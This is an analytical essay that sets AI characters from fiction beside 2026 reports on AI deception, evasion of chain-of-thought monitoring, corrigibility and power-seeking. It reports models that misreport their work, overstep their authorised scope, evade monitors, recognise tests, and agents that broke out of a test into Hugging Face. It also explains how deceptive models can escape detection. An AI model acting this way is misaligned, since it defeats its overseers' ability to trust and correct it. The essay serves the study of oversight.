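Of the machines discussed here, Ava in *Ex Machina* best fits the condition for lying to benefit a machine. Nathan, the head of a technology company, invites a young programmer called Caleb to his remote house to judge whether Ava has a mind. She lives behind glass and locked doors. She causes power cuts that switch off the cameras, and during them she tells Caleb not to trust Nathan. Caleb comes to believe that she wants to be with him. He also learns that Nathan plans to wipe her memory and build a new version, so he reprogrammes the doors to let her out. Ava leaves her room, kills Nathan with another robot's help, and leaves Caleb trapped in the house.

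If Ava had told Caleb that she wanted only to leave, he might well have refused to help, and Nathan would have wiped her. Nathan would also have wiped her if they had caught her lying. This is the last row of the table, where no penalty deters lying because the worst will happen anyway. The experiments in which AI models threatened with replacement resorted to blackmail have a similar structure. Nathan could have removed Ava's reason to lie only by giving her an acceptable future if she told the truth.

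In *Ex Machina*, Nathan reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape, which would take imagination and skill at manipulation. She therefore passes by deceiving Caleb, her examiner. The film is weak evidence that intelligent machines tend to deceive, because Nathan has built a test that rewards only deception.

The closest real event resembles the film mainly on the surface. In July 2026, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ava wants to escape her test, but Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the agents as trying to complete their assignment. A guard watching for signs that they wanted freedom would have been looking for the wrong motive.

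In both fiction and real AI testing, an examiner learns less from a subject that knows it is being tested. In *Ex Machina*, Caleb observes how Ava behaves towards someone who can let her out, which tells him little about how she will behave once she is free. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding, in its safety report, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test than GPT-6 Astra had. Good behaviour in a test is less informative when the model recognises the test, even if it does not exploit it.

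### HAL's orders and GPT-6.1 Astra

Kubrick's film never explains why HAL turns on the crew. The best-known explanation comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novel of *2001* and its sequel, *2010*. HAL's makers built him for "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment", according to LIMSWiki's *HAL (robot)*. Officials then ordered him to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole, the two astronauts who were awake. The strain causes him to make errors, which lead the astronauts to consider disconnecting him. LitCharts' *2001* notes that in the novel he might have endured the conflict without the threat of disconnection, which to him means death. According to *2010*, killing the crew also resolves the contradiction, because HAL then has nobody to keep the secret from.

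Kubrick explained HAL's breakdown differently. In a 1969 interview quoted in The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in “2001”?*, he said that HAL had an emotional crisis because he could not accept evidence that he was fallible. This explanation does not involve concealment, so people who cite HAL as a warning about conflicting instructions are relying on Clarke's account.

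One step in Clarke's chain of events is also weak. Plenty of computer systems withhold confidential records from unauthorised users without malfunctioning. HAL could have told the astronauts, accurately and discreetly, that there were matters he wasn't free to discuss. His breakdown requires officials to forbid even this answer, and HAL to have something like a conscience that the secret could trouble.

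The condition for profitable lying applies only to the second half of HAL's story. At first he keeps the secret because he has been ordered to, and he gains nothing by it. After the astronauts discuss disconnecting him, he is in much the same position as Ava.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had shown a milder conflict between demands and that it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking with them. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that it used external tools and services without asking permission.

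OpenAI had been trying to reduce what it calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, and Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did this less. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. As with HAL, each demand is sensible by itself, but problems arise when a system has to satisfy both.

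The likeness ends there, because HAL had an explicit order to conceal something and none of these accounts suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra did. The accounts also don't establish that the model overstepped its limits and then covered this up, as a person might, because they don't show that the two problems occurred together. They all rely on one *Wall Street Journal* report and give no error rates or transcripts. A false report of this kind could as easily come from a bad summary as from a strategy. The safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra, in the passage that thezvi quotes, describes something closer to concealment than to a false statement. That model and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra.

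According to Engadget, OpenAI plans to keep the same underlying model and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Rewarding honest reports raises *H* in the condition, but this works only if the people or programs giving the reward can tell an honest report from a merely convincing one, so *q* has to rise too. Otherwise the training could reward whatever pleases the reader, as the GPT-4o update did.

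### Ash and the company behind him

Ash deceives the crew on behalf of the company. When a crew member returns to the ship with a creature attached to his face, Ripley, the officer in charge, refuses to let him in because of quarantine rules. Ash opens the door anyway. Much later, Ripley uses the captain's access to the ship's computer and discovers that Ash was following a company order to bring back the creature, even if the crew had to be sacrificed. Ash tries to kill her, and in the fight the others discover that he is a robot. They reconnect his severed head to question it, and because he has no secret left to protect, he tells them frankly that they have almost no chance of surviving.

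The condition fits if *G*, *L* and *H* represent the company's gains and losses. The creature is valuable, and honesty is worth little because few crews would volunteer to fetch the creature. The loss from discovery is also small, because the ship is far from Earth and crew members who die can't report the deception. With *G* = 10, *L* = 5 and *H* = 0, deceiving the crew benefits the company more than honesty unless the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. Retraining Ash would not change these numbers. Only someone with power over the company, such as a court, could make the deception unprofitable.

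Real chatbots also receive orders that users do not normally see. Developers place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed this text to reduce the flattery before it restored the older model. The change was meant to make the system more honest, but a system prompt could also contain an instruction to favour a product or avoid a subject. Such an instruction would reach far more people than Ash could, since ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI.

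### Whether a language model can lie

Many critics object to calling any of this behaviour "lying". Lying requires belief and intention, and it is far from clear that a language model has either. The evidence on sycophancy somewhat supports the objection. If a user's opinion biases the model's search before it has found an answer, the model never has the true answer while asserting the opposite. "Lying" is a better description when an agent has a record of its actions and reports something different, but even then the mismatch could be a mistake.

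In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2024) objects more broadly that people who read fiction literally come to treat AI systems as agents, and that fear of autonomous machines then takes the place of responsibility for the damage the AI industry does to society and the environment. She sees *2001* as part of a cycle, because Kubrick consulted computer scientists and his film later influenced research. The film *2010* contains a version of her point when HAL's creator says that HAL "was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie" (quoted in an online history of computers in film, under *2001*).

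Researchers can still test whether an agent's false reports are strategic. They can give it the same task many times and change only the chance of detection, *q*, for example by telling it in half the runs that someone will check its report against the records. If false reports are equally common in both halves, a mistake or a habit is the more likely explanation. If they are rarer when the agent expects a check, its honesty depends on *q*, whether or not anyone calls that lying. This test would miss Herbie's lies, because he lies even when he is certain to be found out, and it would probably miss sycophancy for the same reason.

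Heffernan's objection is strongest in the GPT-4o case. Saying that the model lied to its users leaves out the people who added the thumbs-up score and released the update despite their testers' doubts. Asimov's story ends with a similar injustice. Calvin's last word to Herbie is "Liar!", although he had only followed the law that her company built into him.

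## Honest machines and machines whose minds can be inspected

One response to machines like Herbie and Ash is to build machines that tell the truth. In Christopher Nolan's film *Interstellar* (2014), TARS, a robot on a space mission, has adjustable levels of humour and honesty. Its honesty is set to 90%, and the pilot, Cooper, leaves it there after TARS explains that complete honesty isn't always the most tactful or the safest way to talk to emotional beings.

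It is unclear what the 90% measures, and a single figure for honesty means little unless we know which subjects the lies are about. If TARS gave a false answer at random one time in ten, the chance that ten answers in a row were all true would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which is too unreliable for flying a ship. If TARS lies only about upsetting subjects, it could give 90 true answers about fuel and temperature and ten false ones about whether the crew will get home, and the figure would still be 90%.

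TARS's honesty also depends on Cooper, who can change the setting, and a worse captain could choose 20%. The most serious lies in the film come from people. Dr Mann, a stranded scientist, sends false reports about his planet so that someone will rescue him. He has also disabled his robot and rigged it to explode, and the explosion kills a crew member who tries to read its records.

### A ban on lying and a duty to report

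In Becky Chambers's novel *A Closed and Common Orbit* (2016), Lovelace, an AI made to run a starship, moves illegally into an artificial human body and takes the name Sidra. Her safety depends on strangers believing that she is human, but her software prevents her from saying anything false.

A ban on false statements still lets Sidra stay silent or mislead people with true statements, but only until someone asks a direct question. If a stranger asks whether she is human, she can't say yes. She can change the subject, but a human would have answered, so the evasion gives her away. The rule makes sense for a ship's computer, because the crew need true reports about air and fuel. Its designers had no reason to consider that a ship might need protection from people. Sidra eventually has a friend remove the rule from her code, which makes her safer but gives everyone else less reason to trust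 what she says.

In Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* (2019), a machine's honesty harms its owners. Charlie, who lives in an alternative 1980s London, buys an artificial man called Adam and shares him with his girlfriend, Miranda. Years earlier, a man raped Miranda's friend, who then killed herself. Miranda took revenge by falsely claiming that he had raped her too, and he went to prison. Adam records Miranda admitting this and sends the recording to the police. Charlie attacks Adam with a hammer, and Miranda receives a one-year sentence.

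Adam could have kept Miranda's secret without lying, by saying nothing. He acts as though he has a duty not to lie and also a duty to the law, rather than to his owners, to report what he knows. Many people would want a machine that never lied to them and never talked about them, but someone facing a false accusation would prefer one like Adam. The novel doesn't separate the effects of honesty from those of Adam's other behaviour very well, because he also gives Charlie and Miranda's money to good causes without asking. Charlie and Miranda might have had as much trouble with a machine that kept secrets but acted on its own moral judgement.

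The other characters also have to know that a machine is honest. Cooper takes TARS's word that its honesty setting is 90%, but a robot set to 20% could give the same answer.

### One altered robot among sixty-three

"Little Lost Robot" (1947), reprinted with "Liar!" in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), is about finding one lying robot among many truthful ones. At Hyper Base, a research station on an asteroid, robots keep dragging scientists out of gamma radiation that is harmless to people in small doses but destroys robots. The government therefore orders a few robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to harm a person but lets them stand by while someone comes to harm. A physicist, Gerald Black, swears at one of them, Nestor 10, and tells it to go and lose itself. It hides among 62 normal robots of the same model, and when questioned, all 63 deny having worked at the base.

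The robots look alike because the government feared a public outcry and wanted the alteration kept secret. The manufacturer left serial numbers off the whole model and ordered the altered robots not to reveal what they were. Even Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist from "Liar!", didn't know about them. She first suggests destroying all 63, at $30,000 each, but her colleague Peter Bogert wants to find the altered one.

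Each robot starts with a 1 in 63 chance of being Nestor 10, or about 1.6%. How far a robot's behaviour in a test changes this depends on two numbers. Let *a* be the probability that the altered robot would behave in that way, and *n* the probability that a normal robot would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the new chance as

*a*/(*a* + 62*n*)

If the two kinds of robot are equally likely to behave that way, *a* equals *n* and the answer is still 1/63. The table assumes that each kind of robot always behaves as it does in the story.

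| What a robot does | *a* | *n* | Chance that it is Nestor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives normal answers in an interview | 1 | 1 | 1/63 |
| Jumps up to save a man from a falling weight | 1 | 1 | 1/63 |
| Stays seated when live cables are in the way | 1 | 1 | 1/63 |
| Stays seated in the final test | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gets up in the final test | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first three rows, different types behave alike, so an observer learns nothing about which is which. Economists call this pooling. In the last two rows the types behave differently, which is called separating. Whether a test separates the types often depends on how much the one with something to hide would lose by copying the others.

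Nestor 10 easily copies the normal robots in the interviews. Calvin spends five hours asking every robot the same questions, and Bogert finds nothing unusual in the wording or timing of their replies. Copying is almost as easy in the second test, where a weight falls towards a seated man and a beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The First Law forces the 62 normal robots to jump up all ten times, even after they know that the man is safe. Nestor 10 could stay where he is, but he jumps too.

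In the third test, Calvin tries to make it dangerous for Nestor 10 to copy the normal robots. She tells all the robots that the cables between them and the man will kill them. The First Law should still compel the normal robots to go to him, while Nestor 10, who has no such compulsion, should save himself. But all 63 stay seated. One of them had persuaded the others the night before that a robot who dies on the way cannot save anybody, so the normal robots do what Calvin expected only Nestor 10 to do.

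For the final test, Calvin has each robot told that gamma rays will lie between it and the person in danger, so that a rescue would be suicidal, and then keeps the robots from talking to each other. She actually uses infrared, which is harmless. Normal robots can detect radiation but cannot tell one kind from another, as Nestor 10 learned to do at Hyper Base. He recognises the infrared, expects the others to attempt the rescue, and takes two steps before he realises that none of them has moved.

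Nestor 10 could have passed the final test by sitting still. It catches him only because he makes a mistake, which Calvin attributes to his pride in knowing more than humans. The same test probably wouldn't work twice. When Bogert suggests quizzing the robots on physics, Calvin refuses because Nestor 10 could pretend not to know the answers and would then be on his guard. AI models that recognise a test create the same problem for the people testing them.

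Calvin also insists on a difference visible to the naked eye, which makes statistical sense with so many innocent suspects. Suppose Nestor 10 had a 50% chance of falling for the trick, and each normal robot had a 1% chance of moving by accident. If exactly one robot moved, the chance that it was Nestor 10 would be only about 61%.

She knows that exactly one of the 63 robots is altered, so when they all behave alike she can tell that the test has failed. A company testing a new AI model often doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If the model passes, the company can't tell from the result whether the model is well behaved or just imitating good behavior.

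### A politician who may be a robot

In "Evidence", which Asimov published a year earlier, a rival claims that Stephen Byerley, a candidate for mayor, is a robot. An X-ray would settle the matter, but Byerley refuses one, citing his right to privacy. Calvin explains that his behaviour can prove only that he is human. Breaking one of the Three Laws would show that he is not a robot, but he might keep them either because he is a robot or because he is a very good man.

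A clean record proves little, by the same reasoning as before. Suppose Byerley is at first equally likely to be a robot or a human, a robot always keeps the laws, and a man as decent as Byerley has a 90% chance of keeping them for the whole campaign. If Byerley does keep them, the chance that he is a robot rises only from 50% to about 53%.

In "Evidence", a heckler at a public meeting dares Byerley to hit him, and Byerley does. Since a robot cannot strike a human, the voters conclude that Byerley is human and elect him. Calvin later points out that a robot could have thrown the punch if the heckler was also a robot. A test cannot tell a robot from a human if the one being tested can arrange it, so Byerley's opponents should have chosen the heckler themselves. But a proper examination would still have required Byerley's consent. The technology to settle the question already exists, and the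 obstacle to using it is legal and political.

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) consists mainly of lectures by a military supercomputer that has lost interest in war and prefers to discuss humanity and itself. Golem speaks openly, but its mind is so far beyond its listeners' that it has to simplify what it tells them. They can't tell a fair simplification from one that is true but misleading, because that would require understanding the full version.

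### Reading a model's chain of thought

Many real language models work through a problem in writing before they answer, mainly because this improves their performance. Developers can have a second model read this text, called the chain of thought, and flag anything worrying. Reading it is partly like Calvin's interviews, because the model under suspicion writes the text. The text is more informative when the model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps.

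How much the reader learns also depends on who is reading. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which AI readers predicted whether a model's answer was correct. The benefit of seeing the model's reasoning depended substantially on how strong the reader was and whether it could see the original question. Golem's audience had a more extreme version of the same difficulty.

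In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) set out five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, and suggest something developers could report on each.

| Condition | How it can fail | What developers should report |
|---|---|---|
| The text exists and the model needs it for complex reasoning | The model does more of its reasoning internally | Qualified outsiders' access to the raw text and relevant design details |
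| People can read it | The text drifts into shorthand | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | The model makes up reasons after settling on an answer | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or colludes with the model | The share of harmful behaviour it misses |
| The text adds to what actions reveal | Watching the actions alone works as well | How much better a monitor does with the text |

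The third condition is the hardest to check. A model may choose its answer first and then write plausible reasons for it. It may need to write something to reach the answer, even though the words don't describe the process. Or its exact wording may carry information that an ordinary reader would not notice. To look for reasons made up afterwards, researchers insert a hint that changes the model's answer and see whether the text mentions it. They can also alter the text to see whether performance drops, or reword it without changing the meaning. If rewording makes the model do worse, the model was relying on the exact words in a way the reader couldn't see.

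According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring was not running when agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and that it would probably have caught them. Davies and Bearman also warn against punishing a model in training for what it writes in its chain of thought, since this can teach it to hide a bad intention without giving it up. Such training can produce pooling, as in "Little Lost Robot", where the modified robot avoids being found by behaving like the ordinary ones.

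### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to get past OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, describes monitorability as "significantly lower" across most output lengths.

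These results show what Astra can do when told to hide, not that it hides on its own. OpenAI stresses that most of the evidence comes from such tests, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour.

Taken alone, the fall in flags could mean that the new model misbehaves less often or that its monitor misses more. Suppose an old model misbehaves 100 times and its monitor catches 80% of cases, producing 80 flags. If a new model draws 40 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times under an equally good monitor, or 100 times under one that catches only 40%. OpenAI has some evidence for the first explanation, since Astra did better in separate tests of respecting security limits and staying within its permitted scope. OpenAI's monitors also cover a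 model's actions, which are harder to disguise than its reasoning. Still, a developer who reports fewer flags should also report how much misbehavior the monitor misses.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need less reasoning. This makes sense if a model has to write out its steps to solve hard problems, because it couldn't hide them and still get the right answer. Calvin's cables were supposed to work in the same way. But, as Davies and Bearman note, OpenAI also reported that the range of tasks Astra can complete with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded", so it has less to lose by leaving steps out.

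The cause may lie partly in the model's design. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", which pass information through the same layers of the network several times so that the model can do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought readable.

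Other companies report milder versions of the same trend. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, although its chain of thought was still legible and informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version when given the most effective prompt. Davies and Bearman checked what these two companies and OpenAI disclose. None of the three reports on all five conditions, but at least one has reported on each condition, so full reporting looks feasible.

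Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for these results, because checking them requires the raw text. The companies have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. The situation is closer to "Evidence" than to "Little Lost Robot", because a way to inspect the machine exists and the argument is over who may use it. Davies and Bearman propose a compromise in which only qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers and government bodies, see the raw text. Developers have already shared raw chains of thought, under agreed terms, with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems.

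### Looking at internal representations

Calvin and Bogert judge Nestor 10 only by what he says and does. Language model researchers can also look at the patterns of activity inside a model, as Chen and colleagues did when they traced sycophancy through a model's layers. Looking at this activity could help when the chain of thought leaves something out.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a way to find thoughts that a model has not written down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, named after a mathematical tool that records how much each output changes when an input changes slightly. The lens identifies internal patterns that represent concepts the model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does. The researchers call these patterns the model's J-space and found that they carry the intermediate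 steps of silent reasoning.

Anthropic gives the example of "France". Once this concept is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. To test whether the patterns matter, the researchers prevented the model from using them. It still chatted normally, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but could no longer do more complex reasoning. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the patterns changed what the model could do.

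The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that people are conscious of information when it becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the comparison by two neuroscientists who work on that theory. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of Anthropic's researchers, and the company changed its report partly in response. The exchange was useful scrutiny, but not an independent repetition of the experiments.

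For catching a deceptive model, it matters more whether the J-space reveals what the model leaves out than whether it resembles consciousness. If a model were silently working out how to mislead a user, the relevant concepts might appear there even if its chain of thought looked innocent. But a monitor would have to distinguish planning a deception from merely thinking about one, as a model does when it summarises "Liar!". Most of a model's processing also happens outside the J-space, and the lens is designed to find concepts the model could put into words. A mind like Golem's might have important thoughts that human language has no words for, and the lens could miss them.

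## Machines that rule, and people who rule through machines

Catching a machine in a lie is only useful if somebody can still switch it off, retrain it or take away its job. In many stories nobody can, because people have already given the machine its power, usually for sensible reasons. The four stories below show different ways this happens.

| Story | What people hand over, and why | When they lose the ability to take it back |
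|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | Labour and fighting, because robots are cheap | When armies and industries depend on robots too heavily for anyone to stop making them |
| *Colossus* | Nuclear weapons, because people might use them in a panic | When the designers seal the computer off |
| "With Folded Hands" | Chores, and then anything risky, because the service is free and excellent | When the inventor locks the robots' rule against any change |
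| "The Evitable Conflict" | Economic planning, because machines do it better | When the machines start removing their critics from important jobs |

### A workforce that revolts

In the 1923 English stage version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a company sells artificial people, called robots, as cheap workers. Ten years into the story, the robots seize the world's firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships, and kill everyone except one builder.

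People had plenty of warning. American workers had smashed robots, and other people had armed the robots against them. Governments had then bought robot soldiers and fought wars with them, and human births had stopped. Since a robot lasts about twenty years at most, people could still have got rid of them all by closing the factory and waiting. But that had long been politically impossible, because shareholders, manufacturers and governments all wanted more robots. Universities petitioned for limits on production, but nobody dared to call for a halt.

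During the final siege, the factory's managers disagree about what caused the revolt. Dr Gall blames himself, because he secretly made a few hundred robots more like humans. Busman, who keeps the accounts, replies that Gall changed only one robot in a million and that the real cause is the sheer number of robots. Gall is partly right, since Radius, who leads the revolt, is one of the robots he changed. But if Busman is right too, finding and repairing those robots would only have delayed the disaster.

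Radius says he wants to be master over people. Many researchers worry that machines without this wish might seek power anyway because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that machines with very different goals have reason to use the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later developed it. Suppose a machine's goal is to bring about one of ten outcomes. Switching it off leads to one of them, and leaving it on keeps the other nine within reach. If each outcome is equally likely to be the goal, the machine has a reason to stay on in nine cases out of ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this in 2021.

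Critics object that developers don't choose goals at random, and can train a machine to stop when someone tells it to. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that the thesis is weak even for random goals. He found that agents with such goals would tend to keep their options open and their desires unchanged, but would have no general bias towards self-preservation or gathering resources. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents modestly supports the thesis, since the agents broke into other systems to complete a test.

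Čapek's robots are bad at this kind of reasoning. They kill the people who know how to make robots before securing the formula, which Helena, the wife of the general manager, Domin, burned that morning. Eight million robots wear out in the following year, and the rest can't replace them. Čapek doesn't explain how the revolt began, and Domin can't think of anybody who could have stirred the robots up.

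### A deterrent that nobody can switch off

In D.F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives control of its nuclear weapons to a computer inside a mountain. The government reasons that a machine will not start a war out of fear or anger. The designer, Charles Forbin, gives Colossus its own power supply and defences so that nobody can interfere with it.

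In the film, Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet system called Guardian and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile, and one missile destroys a Soviet oil complex and a town. Technicians later try to disarm the remaining missiles by secretly fitting dummy parts during maintenance. Colossus notices and detonates two missiles in their silos. It then announces that it will rule the world and end war, famine and disease.

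The designers of Colossus deliberately give up human control at the beginning, before the machine has done anything wrong. If one person could switch off a deterrent, an enemy could bribe, threaten or trick that person, so the most convincing deterrent is one that nobody can switch off. But that also means nobody can correct a mistake in its design.

Colossus is a better example of instrumental convergence than Radius, because its job is to prevent war and controlling people is a means to that end. But preventing war does not require curing disease, and Jones never properly explains how a weapons system came to have views on human welfare.

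An off switch might not have saved Forbin, because Colossus would have had a reason to stop him from using it. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described the problem of designing a system that accepts correction, a property they called corrigibility. Suppose that finishing its task is worth 10 to a machine, and that being switched off is worth 0. The machine will give up anything worth less than 10 to avoid being switched off. If the designers make being switched off worth 12, the machine will try to get itself switched off, perhaps by frightening its operators. At exactly 10, it has no reason to seek or avoid being switched off, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch or fit one to any new machine it builds. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

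### Machines that think they know best

In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested getting around part of this problem by making the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose it is considering an action that is worth either 10 or −10 to someone. It can act at once, or it can ask first and let the person switch it off. Switching it off is worth 0. The table gives the average result. In the last column, the person makes the wrong decision 30% of the time.

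| How sure the machine is that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a person who is always right | Ask a person who is sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 7 |

A well-meaning machine that is 60% sure of its judgement does better by asking a person who sometimes makes mistakes, but at 90% it does better by ignoring that person. Relying on machines to ask us therefore works only while they are less confident in their own judgement than in ours.

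Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* (1947), is about robots that have no such doubt. Underhill, who sells clumsy household androids, finds a new shop run entirely by sleek black robots called humanoids, whose rule is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They offer his wife a free trial and tell him it's time to discuss closing his business.

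Once the humanoids are in charge, they put protecting people before obeying them. They forbid anything "dangerous, exciting, or new", in the words of Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*. If people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the wish to rebel and even the memory of it, according to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*.

Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. He had seen people turn his earlier discoveries into weapons, so he locked the humanoids' rule so that no human, including himself, could interfere with it. Fantasy Literature's *The Humanoid Touch by Jack Williamson* describes his failed attempt to destroy the central computer that runs them. The humanoids then operate on him as well, and he wakes up contented. Underhill's planet could have refused the free trial, but nobody could have corrected the rule after Sledge locked it.

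Williamson anticipates the corrigibility problem more clearly than Jones, because his humanoids keep to the purpose their maker gave them, and that purpose is wrong. He doesn't explain how they weigh one harm against another. A humanoid that counted boredom and despair as harms, as Herbie in "Liar!" counted hurt feelings, might have let people keep their tools and sports.

Asimov makes almost the opposite assumption in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). Stephen Byerley, the politician who may be a robot, is now World Co-ordinator, and four huge computers called the Machines plan the economies of the world's four regions. Small things are going wrong. A steel company has produced too much, a canal is behind schedule, and a mercury mine's output has fallen. When Byerley asks for the cause, a Machine tells him it can give no explanation. He suspects that members of an anti-Machine movement are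 disobeying the Machines' instructions.

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", Susan Calvin tells Stephen Byerley that disobeying the Machines that run the world economy wouldn't matter, because they would allow for it in their next answer. She thinks they are causing the recent economic errors on purpose. Each error slightly reduces the influence of someone who opposes the Machines, because losing them would harm humanity. They keep this secret because the truth would hurt people's pride. They follow a version of the First Law that protects humanity as a whole, so concealment is part of their duty.

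Calvin approves. She argues that people have always been at the mercy of economic and social forces they didn't understand, and that the Machines at least mean well. But unlike a recession, the Machines identify their critics and arrange for them to lose their jobs.

Asimov gives the reader no way to discover whether Calvin is wrong. By her reasoning, if steel production is on target, the Machines are working properly, and if it is off target, they must have a good reason. Since no result could count against the Machines, their good record is weak evidence that they can be trusted. Asimov anticipates the worry that people may lose control to an adviser whose advice they could in theory refuse, but he assumes the adviser is good.

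### Dependence with nobody in charge

Unlike Asimov's Machines, the worldwide Machine in E.M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) has no plan. People live alone in underground rooms, where it brings them food, medicine, music and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, a music lecturer, can't get a smaller bed, because all beds are the same size and a different one would require altering the Machine. Airships fly empty because it is easier to keep the service running than to stop it.

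In E. M. Forster's story, the Committee of the Mending Apparatus promises to fix a fault in Vashti's music shortly. She threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but it does not accept personal complaints (HiLobrow, *The Machine Stops (9)*, 2015). People get used to the faults, including bad poetry and smelly bath water, according to Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’* (2021). By this time nobody understands the Machine as a whole. When its repair equipment breaks down too, nobody can save the people inside.

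Vashti's son, Kuno, reminds her that men made the Machine, but nobody now alive could make it again. People lose the ability to live without it when the last people who could repair or replace it die, and nobody notices. This happens without the Machine seizing power or any single decision making people helpless.

Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about the real world in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments, economies and cultures have had to pay attention to people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, people lose much of their bargaining power. A general strike can bring down a government when people do nearly all the work, but would achieve little if they did 2% of it. People could lose this power without hostile machines or a sudden technical advance, because a company or country that kept using people would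 fall behind its competitors.

The losses can also reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to voters, and so less reason to pass laws that protect their jobs.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version of this step by step. AI becomes capable and spreads widely, displaces people from paid work, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. The paper's suggested remedies therefore include meeting people's needs. Forster shows why this may not be enough, since Vashti has everything she needs until the day the Machine fails, and Williamson's humanoids also provide for everyone.

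*The Machine Stops* also raises a problem for the theory. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose power. In Forster's story, progress stops once people have lost the skills to sustain it. A defender of the theory could reply that AI systems might maintain and improve themselves, which Forster's Machine can't do for long. So the outcome depends on whether AI takes over research and repair as well as ordinary work.

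Forster's story lacks the competition central to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because his Machine has no rival. That competition appears in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, where every government wants more robot soldiers because its neighbours have them, and none can safely be the first to stop.

Gradual dependence on AI makes a less exciting plot than a nuclear launch, and people may find it harder to take seriously. Benson, who teaches military strategy, lists the decay of important skills and institutions among the real risks of AI in The Strategy Bridge's *AI in Fiction and the Future of War*. He worries that dramatic fictional disasters distract from these risks.

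### The Culture and the limits of consent

The strongest case in fiction for letting machines rule is the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by Iain M. Banks. Its thirty trillion people live for centuries without poverty, compulsory work or laws. Vastly intelligent AIs called Minds run its ships and most of its artificial worlds. In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes humans aboard the ships as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

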